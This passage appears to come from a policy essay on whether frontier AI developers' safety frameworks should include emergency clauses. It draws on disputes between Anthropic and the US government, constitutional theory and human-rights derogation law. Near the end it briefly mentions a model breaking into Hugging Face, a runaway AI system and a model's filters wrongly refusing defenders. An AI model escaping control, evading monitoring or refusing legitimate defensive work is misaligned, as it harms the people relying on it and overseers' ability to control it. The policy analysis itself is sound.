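Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive, since the words around it include "sabotage". Anthropic, she noted, had been open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This is a serious problem with the majority's reading, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the secretary could probably find a similar risk in any of them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary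 when Congress's record points to a narrower purpose.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

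### June 2026: from a voluntary framework to an order

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order explicitly states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or clearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could hardly have created a compulsory permit system, because that would need a statute and the order cited none.

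Ten days later the government acted under a statute when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

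Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day. The rule applied only to foreigners, but an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented because Commerce was controlling the mere use of a model.

The government did not publish the letter, but journalists obtained copies. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, describes Lutnick's concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Bloomberg's reporters also saw the letter. Their account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. So Anthropic knew what kind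 of threat the government had in mind, but apparently not why it had to act that week.

The Commerce Department also acted alone. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that the law didn't require them to.

The department relaxed the order in stages, first letting Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 in late June. In the letter granting this access, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable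 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded him.

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, but it held back the general release at the White House's request and offered GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved organisations. OpenAI confirmed this on June 26. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

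Because OpenAI agreed, the government did not need to show that it had any legal power, and OpenAI had no order to challenge in court. It is less clear whether OpenAI was free to refuse. Nobody has shown that officials threatened the company, but it must have known that they had forced its main rival's best models off the market two weeks earlier.

For this reason, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) treats the request to OpenAI as evidence that the Anthropic order began an industry-wide policy.

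### Exceptions written in advance

Officials largely improvised these measures. In other areas, governments have decided beforehand when they may set AI safeguards aside.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but cannot waive the legal review. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for waivers. A waiver applies only to the Pentagon's own rules, so if the deputy secretary had waived the reviews for a weapon that ran on Claude, Anthropic's contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare would still have applied. This helps explain why the Pentagon wanted the ban removed.

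Civilian agencies must meet a stricter standard to waive safety requirements. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told them to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, such as systems that influence who receives public benefits. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must give reasons in writing and report the waiver to the budget office.

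In addition to a narrow derogation, the European Union's AI Act has a broad exclusion for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A member state could therefore ask a developer for a military system without the safeguards the Act would otherwise require. If the developer also sold the system to hospitals, the Act would still cover that use.

The derogation, in Article 46, concerns high-risk systems such as those police use to assess evidence. Companies must normally complete a formal check that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A national authority can temporarily allow a system onto the market while the check is under way, for exceptional reasons including public security and the protection of life. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements. It must also inform the European Commission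 and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system before they ask for permission. If the national authority then refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. This rule removes much of the benefit of acting first and justifying it later, and none of the developers' policies has anything like it. It would work less well for a frontier model, though, because a cyberattack carried out with the model could not be undone.

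A conflict between a developer's safety policy and the state is less likely in China. The State Council's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI among the risks that officials should monitor, alongside threats such as cyberattacks. The country's Emergency Response Law also lets governments requisition private property in a crisis. The plan contains little detail on what an AI developer would have to do, but a company that cited its safety policy to resist an official order would probably fail.

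### Should the government have the last word?

Supporters of government authority point out that nobody elected Anthropic. In February, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) makes a more careful argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

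This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for stopping military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth tried to do. The democratic argument also favours Congress at least as much as the president. If Congress passed a law requiring AI companies to supply the military on any lawful terms, Anthropic would have much less reason to object than it had when Hegseth set a deadline.

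The government may also know things that a developer doesn't. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign service was using Fable 5 through a front company, which the developer would have no way of finding out. The developer would also have a financial reason to doubt the warning, because it had just launched the product. This is the best argument for a power to withdraw models at short notice. The argument would support the June order more strongly if Commerce had consulted the agencies that collect such intelligence, but Kessler's testimony suggests that it did not formally consult them.

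Secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to judge. The government may have good reasons to hide its sources, but in June it kept the order itself from the public, and it later withheld the framework that developers are supposed to follow. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system." A developer can't tell whether it has met a standard it doesn't know, and may conclude that it is safest to stay on good terms with the officials who decide.

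That gives the government an opportunity to retaliate. Lin found that the government had used a national security power to punish a critic, while the D.C. Circuit, ruling on the other designation, found that it had not. Even if the D.C. Circuit is right about the motive, other developers have seen what happened to a company that kept two limits on the use of its model, and that could deter them from keeping similar limits without anyone threatening them directly.

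Finally, the government set no end date for its main measures. Hegseth called his decision final, and the designation was permanent from the day Anthropic received it. The only deadline was about six months for removing Claude. The June controls lasted 18 days, but they ended because Lutnick was satisfied, and he could have kept them longer. If Anthropic had handed over Claude without its limits in February, Lin's ruling six months later would not have undone anything the government had already done with it.

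## Is it better to have an emergency clause or none?

About 90% of national constitutions contain provisions for a state of emergency, according to Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. Seventeen countries have dropped such provisions at some point, mostly after a military or communist takeover, and only Austria has never brought them back. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have moved away from emergency clauses. Anthropic dropped its 2023 clause, and OpenAI's exception applies when rivals are careless, whether or not there is an emergency.

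Scholars disagree more than constitution-writers do about whether to have an emergency clause. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* sorts them into legalists, who want the law to govern a crisis, and extralegalists, who think serious crises call for action outside it. Both camps have ideas a developer could use, though most of their theories assume courts, parliaments or voters that a company doesn't have.

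### The Roman dictator

Two consuls normally governed the Roman Republic, and each could block the other. The Senate could declare an emergency, and the consuls would then appoint a dictator for at most six months. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) notes that the dictator could not be a serving consul and that other officials could not veto his decisions. The consuls had little reason to exaggerate a threat, since the extra power would go to someone else.

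The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter revived this idea in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He studied Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States because, according to FindLaw's *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency*, he expected more crises after the Second World War. Rossiter thought that democracies had survived wars and depressions by temporarily concentrating power, and would do so more safely if they planned for it. His eleven conditions included that the crisis must threaten the constitutional order, and that whoever will hold the emergency powers must not declare the emergency or decide when it ends. Before using the powers, the government must arrange for them to end. None of its emergency measures may be permanent, and afterwards it must return as fully as possible to the way things were.

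Germany was Rossiter's hardest case. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president govern by emergency decree. Presidents used it more than 200 times, and in 1933 Hitler's government used it to suspend civil liberties. Rossiter wrote his conditions partly in response, but someone still has to enforce them. Van den Berge argues in *Roman Dictatorship* that informal restraints did more than legal ones to hold Roman dictators back. If so, a modern state could copy Rome's six-month limit and still not restrain its leaders as Rome did.

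A safety framework that followed Rossiter would have an emergency clause that the chief executive could not invoke. OpenAI's competitor clause fails this test, because OpenAI's leadership would presumably decide both whether a rival's model justifies weaker safeguards and how far to weaken them. The board could make the first decision instead. Finding a Roman-style outsider to make the second would be harder, because nearly everyone who understands the models well enough works for the chief executive.

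### Schmitt and the unforeseeable

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, thought it largely futile to draft conditions for when emergency powers apply. In *Political Theology* (1922), he argued that no rule can describe an emergency in advance, because an emergency is what the rules did not anticipate. He thought a constitution can at most indicate who will act, and that whoever decides an emergency has arrived is the real sovereign, whatever the constitution says about ordinary times.

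The first part of his argument applies well to AI. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a company that can misjudge its own model that much is unlikely to write a complete list of emergencies.

But a drafter doesn't need to foresee an event to regulate the response. A six-month limit works equally well for an invasion and an epidemic. Voigt adds that the average constitution lasts less than 20 years, so countries have had many chances to update their emergency provisions. Developers can update their rules even more easily. Where threats are hard to predict, Voigt would rather require more people to agree than try to list every cause.

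Schmitt's view still suggests reading a safety framework with less attention to the triggers and more to who decides. The decision-maker may be outside the company. In June 2026 the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter, and its two best models were offline the same day.

### A clause or a new law?

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino distinguish two ways for a constitutional state to handle a crisis. In the constitutional model, which they also call neo-Roman, the constitution provides special powers that lapse when the emergency ends. Weimar Germany and present-day France are examples. In the legislative model, parliament passes a statute, as the US Congress did with the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Ferejohn and Pasquino observe that established democracies now rarely use their constitutional emergency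 powers and prefer to legislate.

When emergency powers come from legislation, parliament can monitor how the executive uses them, investigate abuses, and extend or withdraw the powers. But Voigt stresses that an emergency statute is ordinary law and does not end with the emergency, so a country may permanently lose some of its civil liberties.

For a developer, the constitutional model would mean suspending commitments under an emergency clause, and the legislative model would mean amending them. Anthropic followed the legislative model when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. That model depends on a legislature separate from the executive, and Anthropic's board is at least formally separate from its management. At OpenAI the two roles are nearly combined, because its leadership normally decides on both framework changes and releases.

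A company has less reason than a state to give its executives emergency powers. The usual reason is that parliaments are slow, but a company's board has far fewer members and can meet by video within hours. Even parliaments can act faster than this argument suggests. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which is more than 300 pages long, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra was at the Critical level, which was ample time to consult the directors. A developer might need to act without its board in an attack that unfolds over minutes, but probably not in a race with a competitor.

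### Breaking the rule openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, assumes that officials who face a catastrophe will do whatever they think necessary, regardless of the constitution, and that if the law permits this, the exception will probably spread into normal times. Gross, a law professor, would therefore keep the rule absolute and accept that officials may sometimes break it, provided they do so openly and for the public good. The public would then decide whether to punish them or approve what they did.

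Gross's main example is a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and won't reveal where it is. He expects the police to torture her whether or not it is legal. Under his model, torture remains illegal, and the officers must admit to it and risk prosecution, lawsuits or the loss of their jobs. Parliament may later grant them immunity, or a jury may refuse to convict. Because the officers can't count on this, they have a strong reason to act only if they are sure the danger is extreme.

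Something similar happened to Captain George Little of the USS *Boston*, who seized a ship during an undeclared naval war with France. He was following presidential instructions that went further than Congress had allowed. In 1804 the Supreme Court upheld the limit on presidential power, ruling that the seizure was illegal and that Little owed damages. Congress reimbursed him three years later, so he did not bear the cost of a decision he had made in good faith.

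Approval can become automatic, though. Gross acknowledges that the US government now almost always pays when a court holds one of its officials personally liable for violating the constitution. The public would also be judging the executive during a crisis, when support for it tends to be strong. And officials may not confess. In the bomb case, Gross expects the police to deny the torture or claim it was lawful.

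Under this theory, a safety framework would have no emergency clause. The policy might require specified safeguards, without exception, before the company releases a model that reaches a certain threshold. A chief executive who released one without them would have to announce the breach, explain it and accept the consequences. This would work only for definite promises, since nobody can violate a statement of what the company expects to do.

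### Who could judge a company?

A group could fill the public's role only if it learned about the breach and could punish the people responsible. Ideally, it would not profit from the breach.

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, but it may not be able to enforce the dismissal. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board that tried to punish a breach of a safety framework could face the same revolt, although Altman's removal was not about such a breach. Employees can punish a company by resigning, and some Anthropic employees can read its unredacted Risk Reports. However, many employees hold shares and would gain if the breach helped the company win customers.

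Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a better candidate. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they could use their say over the board's membership to replace directors who had supported a breach. This punishment would be slow and indirect, and nobody knows whether the trustees would use it against a popular and successful management.

Regulators and courts can impose heavier penalties, but only if the company broke the law as well as its promise. Legislators could close that gap by making some of the promises legally binding. A more basic weakness is that judgment afterwards can come too late to protect the people a dangerous model might harm, because no one can recall a stolen model the way Congress could give Little his money back.

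### Trusting the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, think judges should largely defer to the executive in an emergency. Their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007) treats security and liberty as goods that a government has to trade against each other. In Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they explain that a well-functioning government gives up some liberty when this brings a more valuable gain in security, and restores it when the danger has passed. They see no reason to expect judges to strike a better balance. In an emergency, the executive usually has more information than a court, and waiting for a ruling can do harm.

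Much depends on what "well-functioning" means. Posner and Vermeule mean a government that makes no systematic errors, wants to maximise the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty as to restrict it. In the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, the law professor Aziz Huq concedes that they argue cogently against the common fears that governments panic, that they put unfair burdens on minorities, and that emergency powers only ever grow. But he accuses them of "legerdemain". The US government's detention of large numbers of its citizens of Japanese descent during the Second World War is a troubling case. The Supreme Court deferred to the government, and Voigt doubts that the detentions helped win the war.

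Under a framework designed on this theory, the chief executive would decide when to set safeguards aside, and nobody would review the decision. OpenAI's framework is fairly close to this, although its board can reverse decisions. The theory's point about information applies well to AI developers, since directors and trustees depend on staff to tell them what a model can do. Its point about motives applies less well, because a president who gives up too much liberty at least governs the people who lose it and may have to ask them for their votes. A developer that releases a dangerous model early gets the revenue, while most of the risk falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

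### Legality throughout

In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus holds that the law still applies in emergencies. Drawing mainly on cases from Britain, Australia and Canada, he argues that law is a moral resource that can guide a state even under great stress. He gives parliament and the executive, as well as judges, the task of upholding it. If the courts are too slow or know too little to review detentions, for instance, parliament can set up a specialised tribunal that sees the secret evidence.

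Dyzenhaus distinguishes legal black holes, in which officials act without any legal constraint, from what he calls grey holes, in which a detainee has some procedural rights but too few to contest the government's case effectively. He considers grey holes worse because they make unchecked power look lawful.

The obvious difficulty for Dyzenhaus's view is that judges have often deferred to the executive in wartime, as they did over the detention of Japanese Americans. Dyzenhaus himself criticises their record. He can reply that this is a reason to build better institutions and that giving up on review would make things worse. Posner and Vermeule would answer that better institutions will defer too, because the reviewers will still know less than the executive.

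Dyzenhaus's distinction is useful for reading developers' policies. If Anthropic deliberately dropped a safeguard in a crisis, its rule on departures would look quite like a grey hole, because the company would have to report the decision later but would not need anyone's approval. His approach would require the company to give its reasons at the time to someone with enough access and authority to reject them.

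### Do written provisions change what governments do?

These theories predict different behaviour, and researchers have tested some of the predictions on states. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) found that the easier a constitution makes it to declare an emergency, the more often governments declare one. That supports the worry that a clause invites use. But according to research that Voigt summarises, countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions are significantly more likely to declare emergencies than countries that have them. Most countries without such provisions have emergency statutes instead, so leaving emergencies out of the constitution doesn't remove the power to declare them.

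Governments also break the rules they have. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and classified 115 (13%) as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies and after political turmoil. Among emergencies that followed domestic events, they were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency, although a longer list might be expected to make it easier to stay within the law.

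In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt estimated how the logarithm of the number of deaths from natural disasters varied with the powers that a constitution gives the executive in an emergency. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 by averaging three items: the powers to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to seize property or censor the media. They controlled for the number of people the disasters affected, population, income, type of government, region and year.

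Greater emergency powers were associated with more deaths. The coefficient of 0.807 implies that a country with the maximum score would have about 2.2 times as many deaths as a similar country with a score of zero, though the standard error of 0.296 gives a wide range of roughly 1.25 to 4 times. Few countries differ by the full scale, and a gap of one third of it corresponds to about 31% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. How easy it was to declare an emergency made no clear difference to the death toll.

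Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments use disasters as a pretext to pursue other aims, but another of their results makes this less certain. The link between emergency powers and deaths was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, though these estimates are imprecise. If officials were causing deaths by misusing these powers, one would expect the link to be stronger when they had formally obtained them. The model also explains about 79% of the variation between countries but only 4% of the changes within a country over time. Countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may differ from others in ways the model does not control for, such as corruption or poor emergency services.

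The study also cannot show whether a modest clause is better than none, because every country in it had an emergency provision, whether generous or modest. Two older studies of political repression did examine whether and how constitutions provide for emergencies, but their results conflict. Christian Davenport found in 1996 that governments were less repressive where the constitution mentioned emergency powers. Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found in 2004 that tighter limits on those powers were associated with more human rights abuses.

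### The developer's choice

A developer whose policy doesn't cover emergencies can still set its safeguards aside by rewriting the policy. This option is attractive even to a developer with a clause it could invoke, as Anthropic showed in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy instead of invoking its competitor clause. Rewriting the policy required no evidence about any particular rival.

Once investors and product teams know that an emergency clause exists, they can press the developer to invoke it every time a competitor launches a model. The research on states suggests that this risk depends on how the clause is written, and that the powers it grants deserve as much attention as the procedure for invoking it. Voigt also argues that a clause can help people restrain themselves. When they are calm, people know that they overreact to frightening events, so they can use an emergency provision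 to slow themselves down in advance. A developer could likewise adopt a clause before a rival's next release to limit its own reaction.

For most safeguards, a narrow emergency clause is probably better than a policy that says nothing about emergencies. For a few, such as those that protect a model's weights from theft, the policy should perhaps allow no exception. A chief executive who believed breaking the policy was unavoidable would then have to do so openly, as Gross proposes.

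But even a good emergency clause will do little if it is easier to amend the commitment than to use the clause. Suppose a chief executive must prove there is an emergency, announce it and accept an end date to use the clause, but needs only one board vote to delete the safeguard altogether. Most chief executives under pressure would ask the board to delete it.

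## What counts as an emergency, and who should declare it?

A developer that adopts an emergency clause has to define an emergency, which Anthropic's 2023 policy did only by example. International judges have dealt with this problem in human rights law for decades, because governments often claim that a crisis forces them to suspend rights, and the judges have had to decide which claims to believe.

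### The treaty tests

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, lets a state suspend some rights during a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency and may take only measures the situation strictly requires. Those measures must not conflict with the state's other duties under international law or discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is similar but also mentions war.

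The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, sets a high bar for suspending obligations under the treaty. Its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) says that even a war justifies suspension only to the extent that it threatens the life of the nation. It adds that after a natural disaster, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident, a government can usually manage with the limits on movement and assembly that the Covenant allows at any time.

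UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions*, which legal experts drafted in 1984, sets a more detailed test. Under its definition, which the Carter Center quotes, the danger must affect the whole population and all or part of the country. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone are not enough. The state must justify its actions, and it must have set its procedure for proclaiming an emergency before the emergency begins.

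### Lawless v. Ireland and the Greek Case

In July 1957 the Irish government began detaining people without trial on suspicion of working with the Irish Republican Army. One detainee, Gerard Lawless, took his case to Strasbourg. The European Court of Human Rights' 1961 judgment defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community, according to the Court's *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023).

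The Court accepted that Ireland faced an emergency. A secret army was using violence on Irish territory, its operations across the border were damaging relations with the United Kingdom, and its attacks had increased alarmingly since the autumn of 1956. The Court accepted this even though Irish institutions were still working more or less normally, so a government does not have to wait for its institutions to fail before it declares an emergency.

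The judges then considered separately whether detention without trial was necessary. They found that the ordinary courts could not cope, because the IRA's secrecy and the fear it created made evidence hard to collect, and that closing the border would have harmed the whole population. They also gave weight to the safeguards, which let Parliament cancel the powers at any time and let a commission that included two judges secure a detainee's release.

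The Greek colonels who seized power on April 21, 1967 had a much weaker case. They suspended ten articles of the constitution, citing a communist threat, a constitutional crisis and a breakdown of public order. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the Court. In *The Greek Case*, the Commission placed the burden of proof on the government and set four requirements for an emergency. The danger must be actual or imminent, involve the whole nation, threaten the organised life of the community, and be so exceptional that normal restrictions are plainly inadequate.

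The investigators then examined the government's evidence. The police had found few hidden weapons, and those were of poor quality. Of the 23 strikes on the government's own list, eight lasted four hours or less and only two lasted more than two days. Police had cleared occupied university buildings in Salonica within minutes, without the army's help. The prime minister whom the colonels overthrew and his ministers for public order and defence said that there had been no emergency. The colonels had access to every official and secret file, so the investigators counted their failure to produce anything stronger against them.

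A developer also knows more than the people who might challenge it. If it has studied a rival for months and can offer only a few press reports as evidence, outsiders can reasonably conclude that it has nothing better.

Judges usually demand less than this. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide latitude to decide whether an emergency exists, because governments are closer to events. It has accepted emergencies that lasted many years. It also accepted the United Kingdom's claim, after September 11, 2001, that a terrorist attack was imminent, although the London bombings did not happen until 2005. But in 2021 it ruled that Armenia had not shown that post-election demonstrations in Yerevan threatened the life of the nation.

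A developer might ask for the same latitude as states, since it knows its own models best. But a developer that declares its own emergency normally has no equivalent of the court that can reject a state's claim.

### Necessity, proportionality and non-derogable rules

A real emergency does not justify every measure. After September 11, the United Kingdom detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency but found the detentions disproportionate, because the government did not detain British suspects who posed a similar threat.

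A measure is necessary only if ordinary measures would not be enough, and it is proportionate only if its severity, duration and geographic reach fit the danger. The UN ECOSOC principles require the authorities to assess each measure individually. The European Court of Human Rights has refused to let Turkey rely on a derogation outside the territory it covered. OpenAI's competitor clause is similarly limited to one area of capability at a time. A developer in an emergency would also have to show that each safeguard it wanted to loosen was obstructing the response.

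Under the European Convention, the rules that states may not suspend even in an emergency include the bans on torture, slavery and punishment without law, and the right to life except for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant's list is longer and includes freedom of thought and a ban on imprisoning people because they cannot fulfil a contract. The Human Rights Committee gives two reasons for including a rule. Some rules, such as the ban on torture, are so fundamental that international law never allows states to break them. Others, such as the ban on jailing debtors, are included because breaking them can never become necessary, even in a war.

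Necessity is the more useful reason for a developer. It supports absolute rules on protecting model weights from theft and on monitoring models for attempts to escape human control. A crisis in which people depend heavily on a model is a bad time to stop monitoring it, even if monitoring uses computing power the developer says it needs.

The committee adds that a state may not suspend procedures in a way that circumvents a non-derogable right. For an AI developer, these procedures would include keeping logs and letting staff report problems, because without them nobody could tell whether the developer had kept its absolute rules.

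Most constitutions do not list rights that cannot be suspended in an emergency, but a growing number do. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* cites data showing that about 5% of countries protected certain rights this way in 1979 and almost 26% in 2010.

### Separating the declaration from the power

Rossiter thought that whoever gains power from an emergency should not be the one to decide whether the test is met. A president who can declare an emergency alone has little to lose by exaggerating. If parliament must agree, the president has to persuade people who will lose influence if an emergency is declared.

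*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, shows that countries separate the role of declaring an emergency from that of using emergency powers less than one might expect. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017. This arrangement separates the two roles when the head of state is a ceremonial president and the prime minister uses the powers, but not when the president runs the government. Legislatures had the power to declare an emergency in only 10% of countries in 2010, up from about 4% in 1979.

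The share of constitutions that require someone else to approve a declaration of emergency rose from 44% in 1950 to 56% in 2017. The approval usually has to come from the legislature. By 2017, 15% also prohibited dissolving the legislature during an emergency, which stops a leader from removing the body that could refuse approval.

Evidence is mixed on whether checks on declaring an emergency work. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that basic human rights suffered more after natural disasters in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. But Bjørnskov and colleagues found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, possibly because governments skip a vote they expect to lose. A developer could similarly avoid a check by amending the policy that requires it.

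At a developer, Rossiter's condition rules out the chief executive. The board is somewhat better placed to declare an emergency, and the financially independent trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are better still. A government is a good choice only if it doesn't want to use the model. In February 2026 the Pentagon both claimed a military need and stood to benefit as the customer. In a war or a national cyberattack, an agency that would not use the model could confirm the danger, and the trustees could then decide whether loosening a safeguard would help.

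A developer could also tie its clause to an emergency that a legislature has declared, but the law on this is unsettled too. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) notes that 35 US state constitutions contain provisions, based on a Cold War template, for keeping government running after a disaster. Legislatures have rarely used them, so courts have not decided which events would trigger them.

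### Six claims a developer might make

For a company, a threat to "the life of the nation" has to mean a threat to public safety, not to the survival of the business. The developer should show that the danger is imminent and widespread, that its ordinary safeguards are hindering the response, and that loosening them would reduce overall risk.

The most convincing claim of an emergency is that defenders need the model to stop a cyberattack. Suppose an attack has shut down hospitals and power stations across a country, and the model refuses to analyse the attacker's code because its filters misclassify the request as hacking. This would count as an emergency, and the developer could lift those filters for named responders until the systems were running again, but not for the general public, which might include the attackers. If the developer's normal policy already gave vetted defenders this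 access, it would not need an emergency clause.

Another AI system that was out of control could also pass the test, if it were spreading or causing serious damage and people could not shut it down by normal means. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have failed, because it did not threaten the population as a whole. In a worse case, a developer might let its own model carry out cyber operations against the runaway system, or use the model before finishing tests unrelated to that task. But it should not relax the containment or monitoring of its own model, because it might then have two uncontrolled systems to deal with.

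Whether stolen model weights create an emergency depends on the model. The theft of an ordinary chatbot mainly hurts the company, but a hostile group with a model as capable as Astra could threaten a whole country. Filters remain useful after a theft because everyone except the thief still has only the filtered version, though the developer might argue that the thief's unfiltered copy makes them pointless. The theft could justify giving defenders fuller access so they can find and fix software flaws the thief might exploit. The developer should also tighten security around the remaining copies.

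War qualifies as an emergency less often than one might expect. European states have taken part in many military missions abroad, but the European Court of Human Rights observes that none has derogated under Article 15 because of them. But an invasion of the developer's own country would qualify. The developer could then lift its limits on particular military uses and shorten its tests for misuse by the public, if only the armed forces would have access to the model. It would still need to test whether the model follows instructions reliably, especially if it might control weapons.

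A reckless rival may create a real emergency, but a developer usually doesn't need to lower its own safeguards in response, because doing so does nothing to stop the rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The developer has a better argument if, as under Anthropic's 2023 clause, its model would help the defence, for instance by detecting malware written by the rival's model. It should then loosen only the safeguards that block this work.

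Commercial danger cannot justify loosening safety commitments. Only 7.7% of constitutions with emergency provisions name an economic emergency as a ground, compared with 48.6% for war or aggression, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. A developer could reply, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy, that falling behind would leave the lead to less careful companies. That may be true, but it is a prediction about the market that any company could make at any time. Commercial danger is also the most common of the six, so whoever judges the other claims should check whether it is the real motive.

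### Proving that a rival is reckless

The claim about a rival is also hard to prove. Williams and colleagues divide the task into three steps, and a developer can make a mistake at each one.

The developer must first determine whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had established whether the model required them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on what the rival publishes. That information may be incomplete, based on different tests or exaggerated, and a developer that believes an exaggerated claim could wrongly conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

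The developer must then assess the rival's safeguards, and the danger here is that it will underestimate them. The rival may keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing the model from outside may not reveal measures taken before release. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to judge someone else's well.

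Finally, the developer must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. This is hard to show for misuse, because a terrorist could gain from using two models together. It is also hard to show for harms that grow with the number of users. If a second popular chatbot starts giving bad medical advice, more people will receive it, however careless the first company was.

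A developer that wants to lower its safeguards is likely to make errors that favour doing so. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and that competition can make this worse. Even an unbiased developer with an 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right would get all three right only about 51% of the time, assuming the steps were independent. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, but a reckless rival may not cooperate.

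### How many declared emergencies would be real?

Real emergencies are rare, so even an accurate process can produce mostly false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on AI companies.

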